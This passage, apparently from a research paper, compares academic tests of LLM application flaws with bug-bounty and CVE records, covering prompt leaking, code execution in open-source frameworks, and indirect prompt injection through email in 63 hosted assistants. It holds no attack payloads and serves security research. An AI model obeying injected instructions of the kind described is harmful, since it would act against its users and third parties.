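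How much academic tests disagree with bounty and CVE records depends on the type of flaw. They disagree most about prompt leaking and off-task replies, which are easy to cause and usually do little direct harm. The disagreement is smallest for code execution in open-source frameworks, because researchers can demonstrate the damage and most of LLMSmith's findings in those frameworks received a CVE.

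The most worrying disagreement is over indirect prompt injection in hosted assistants. The email attacks could harm someone other than the attacker in all 63 applications, so a loose definition of success can't explain the result. But many such products run only on a vendor's servers, where the vendor can fix a flaw without leaving a public record. Public records are therefore least reliable for a type of application where a successful attack can do serious harm.
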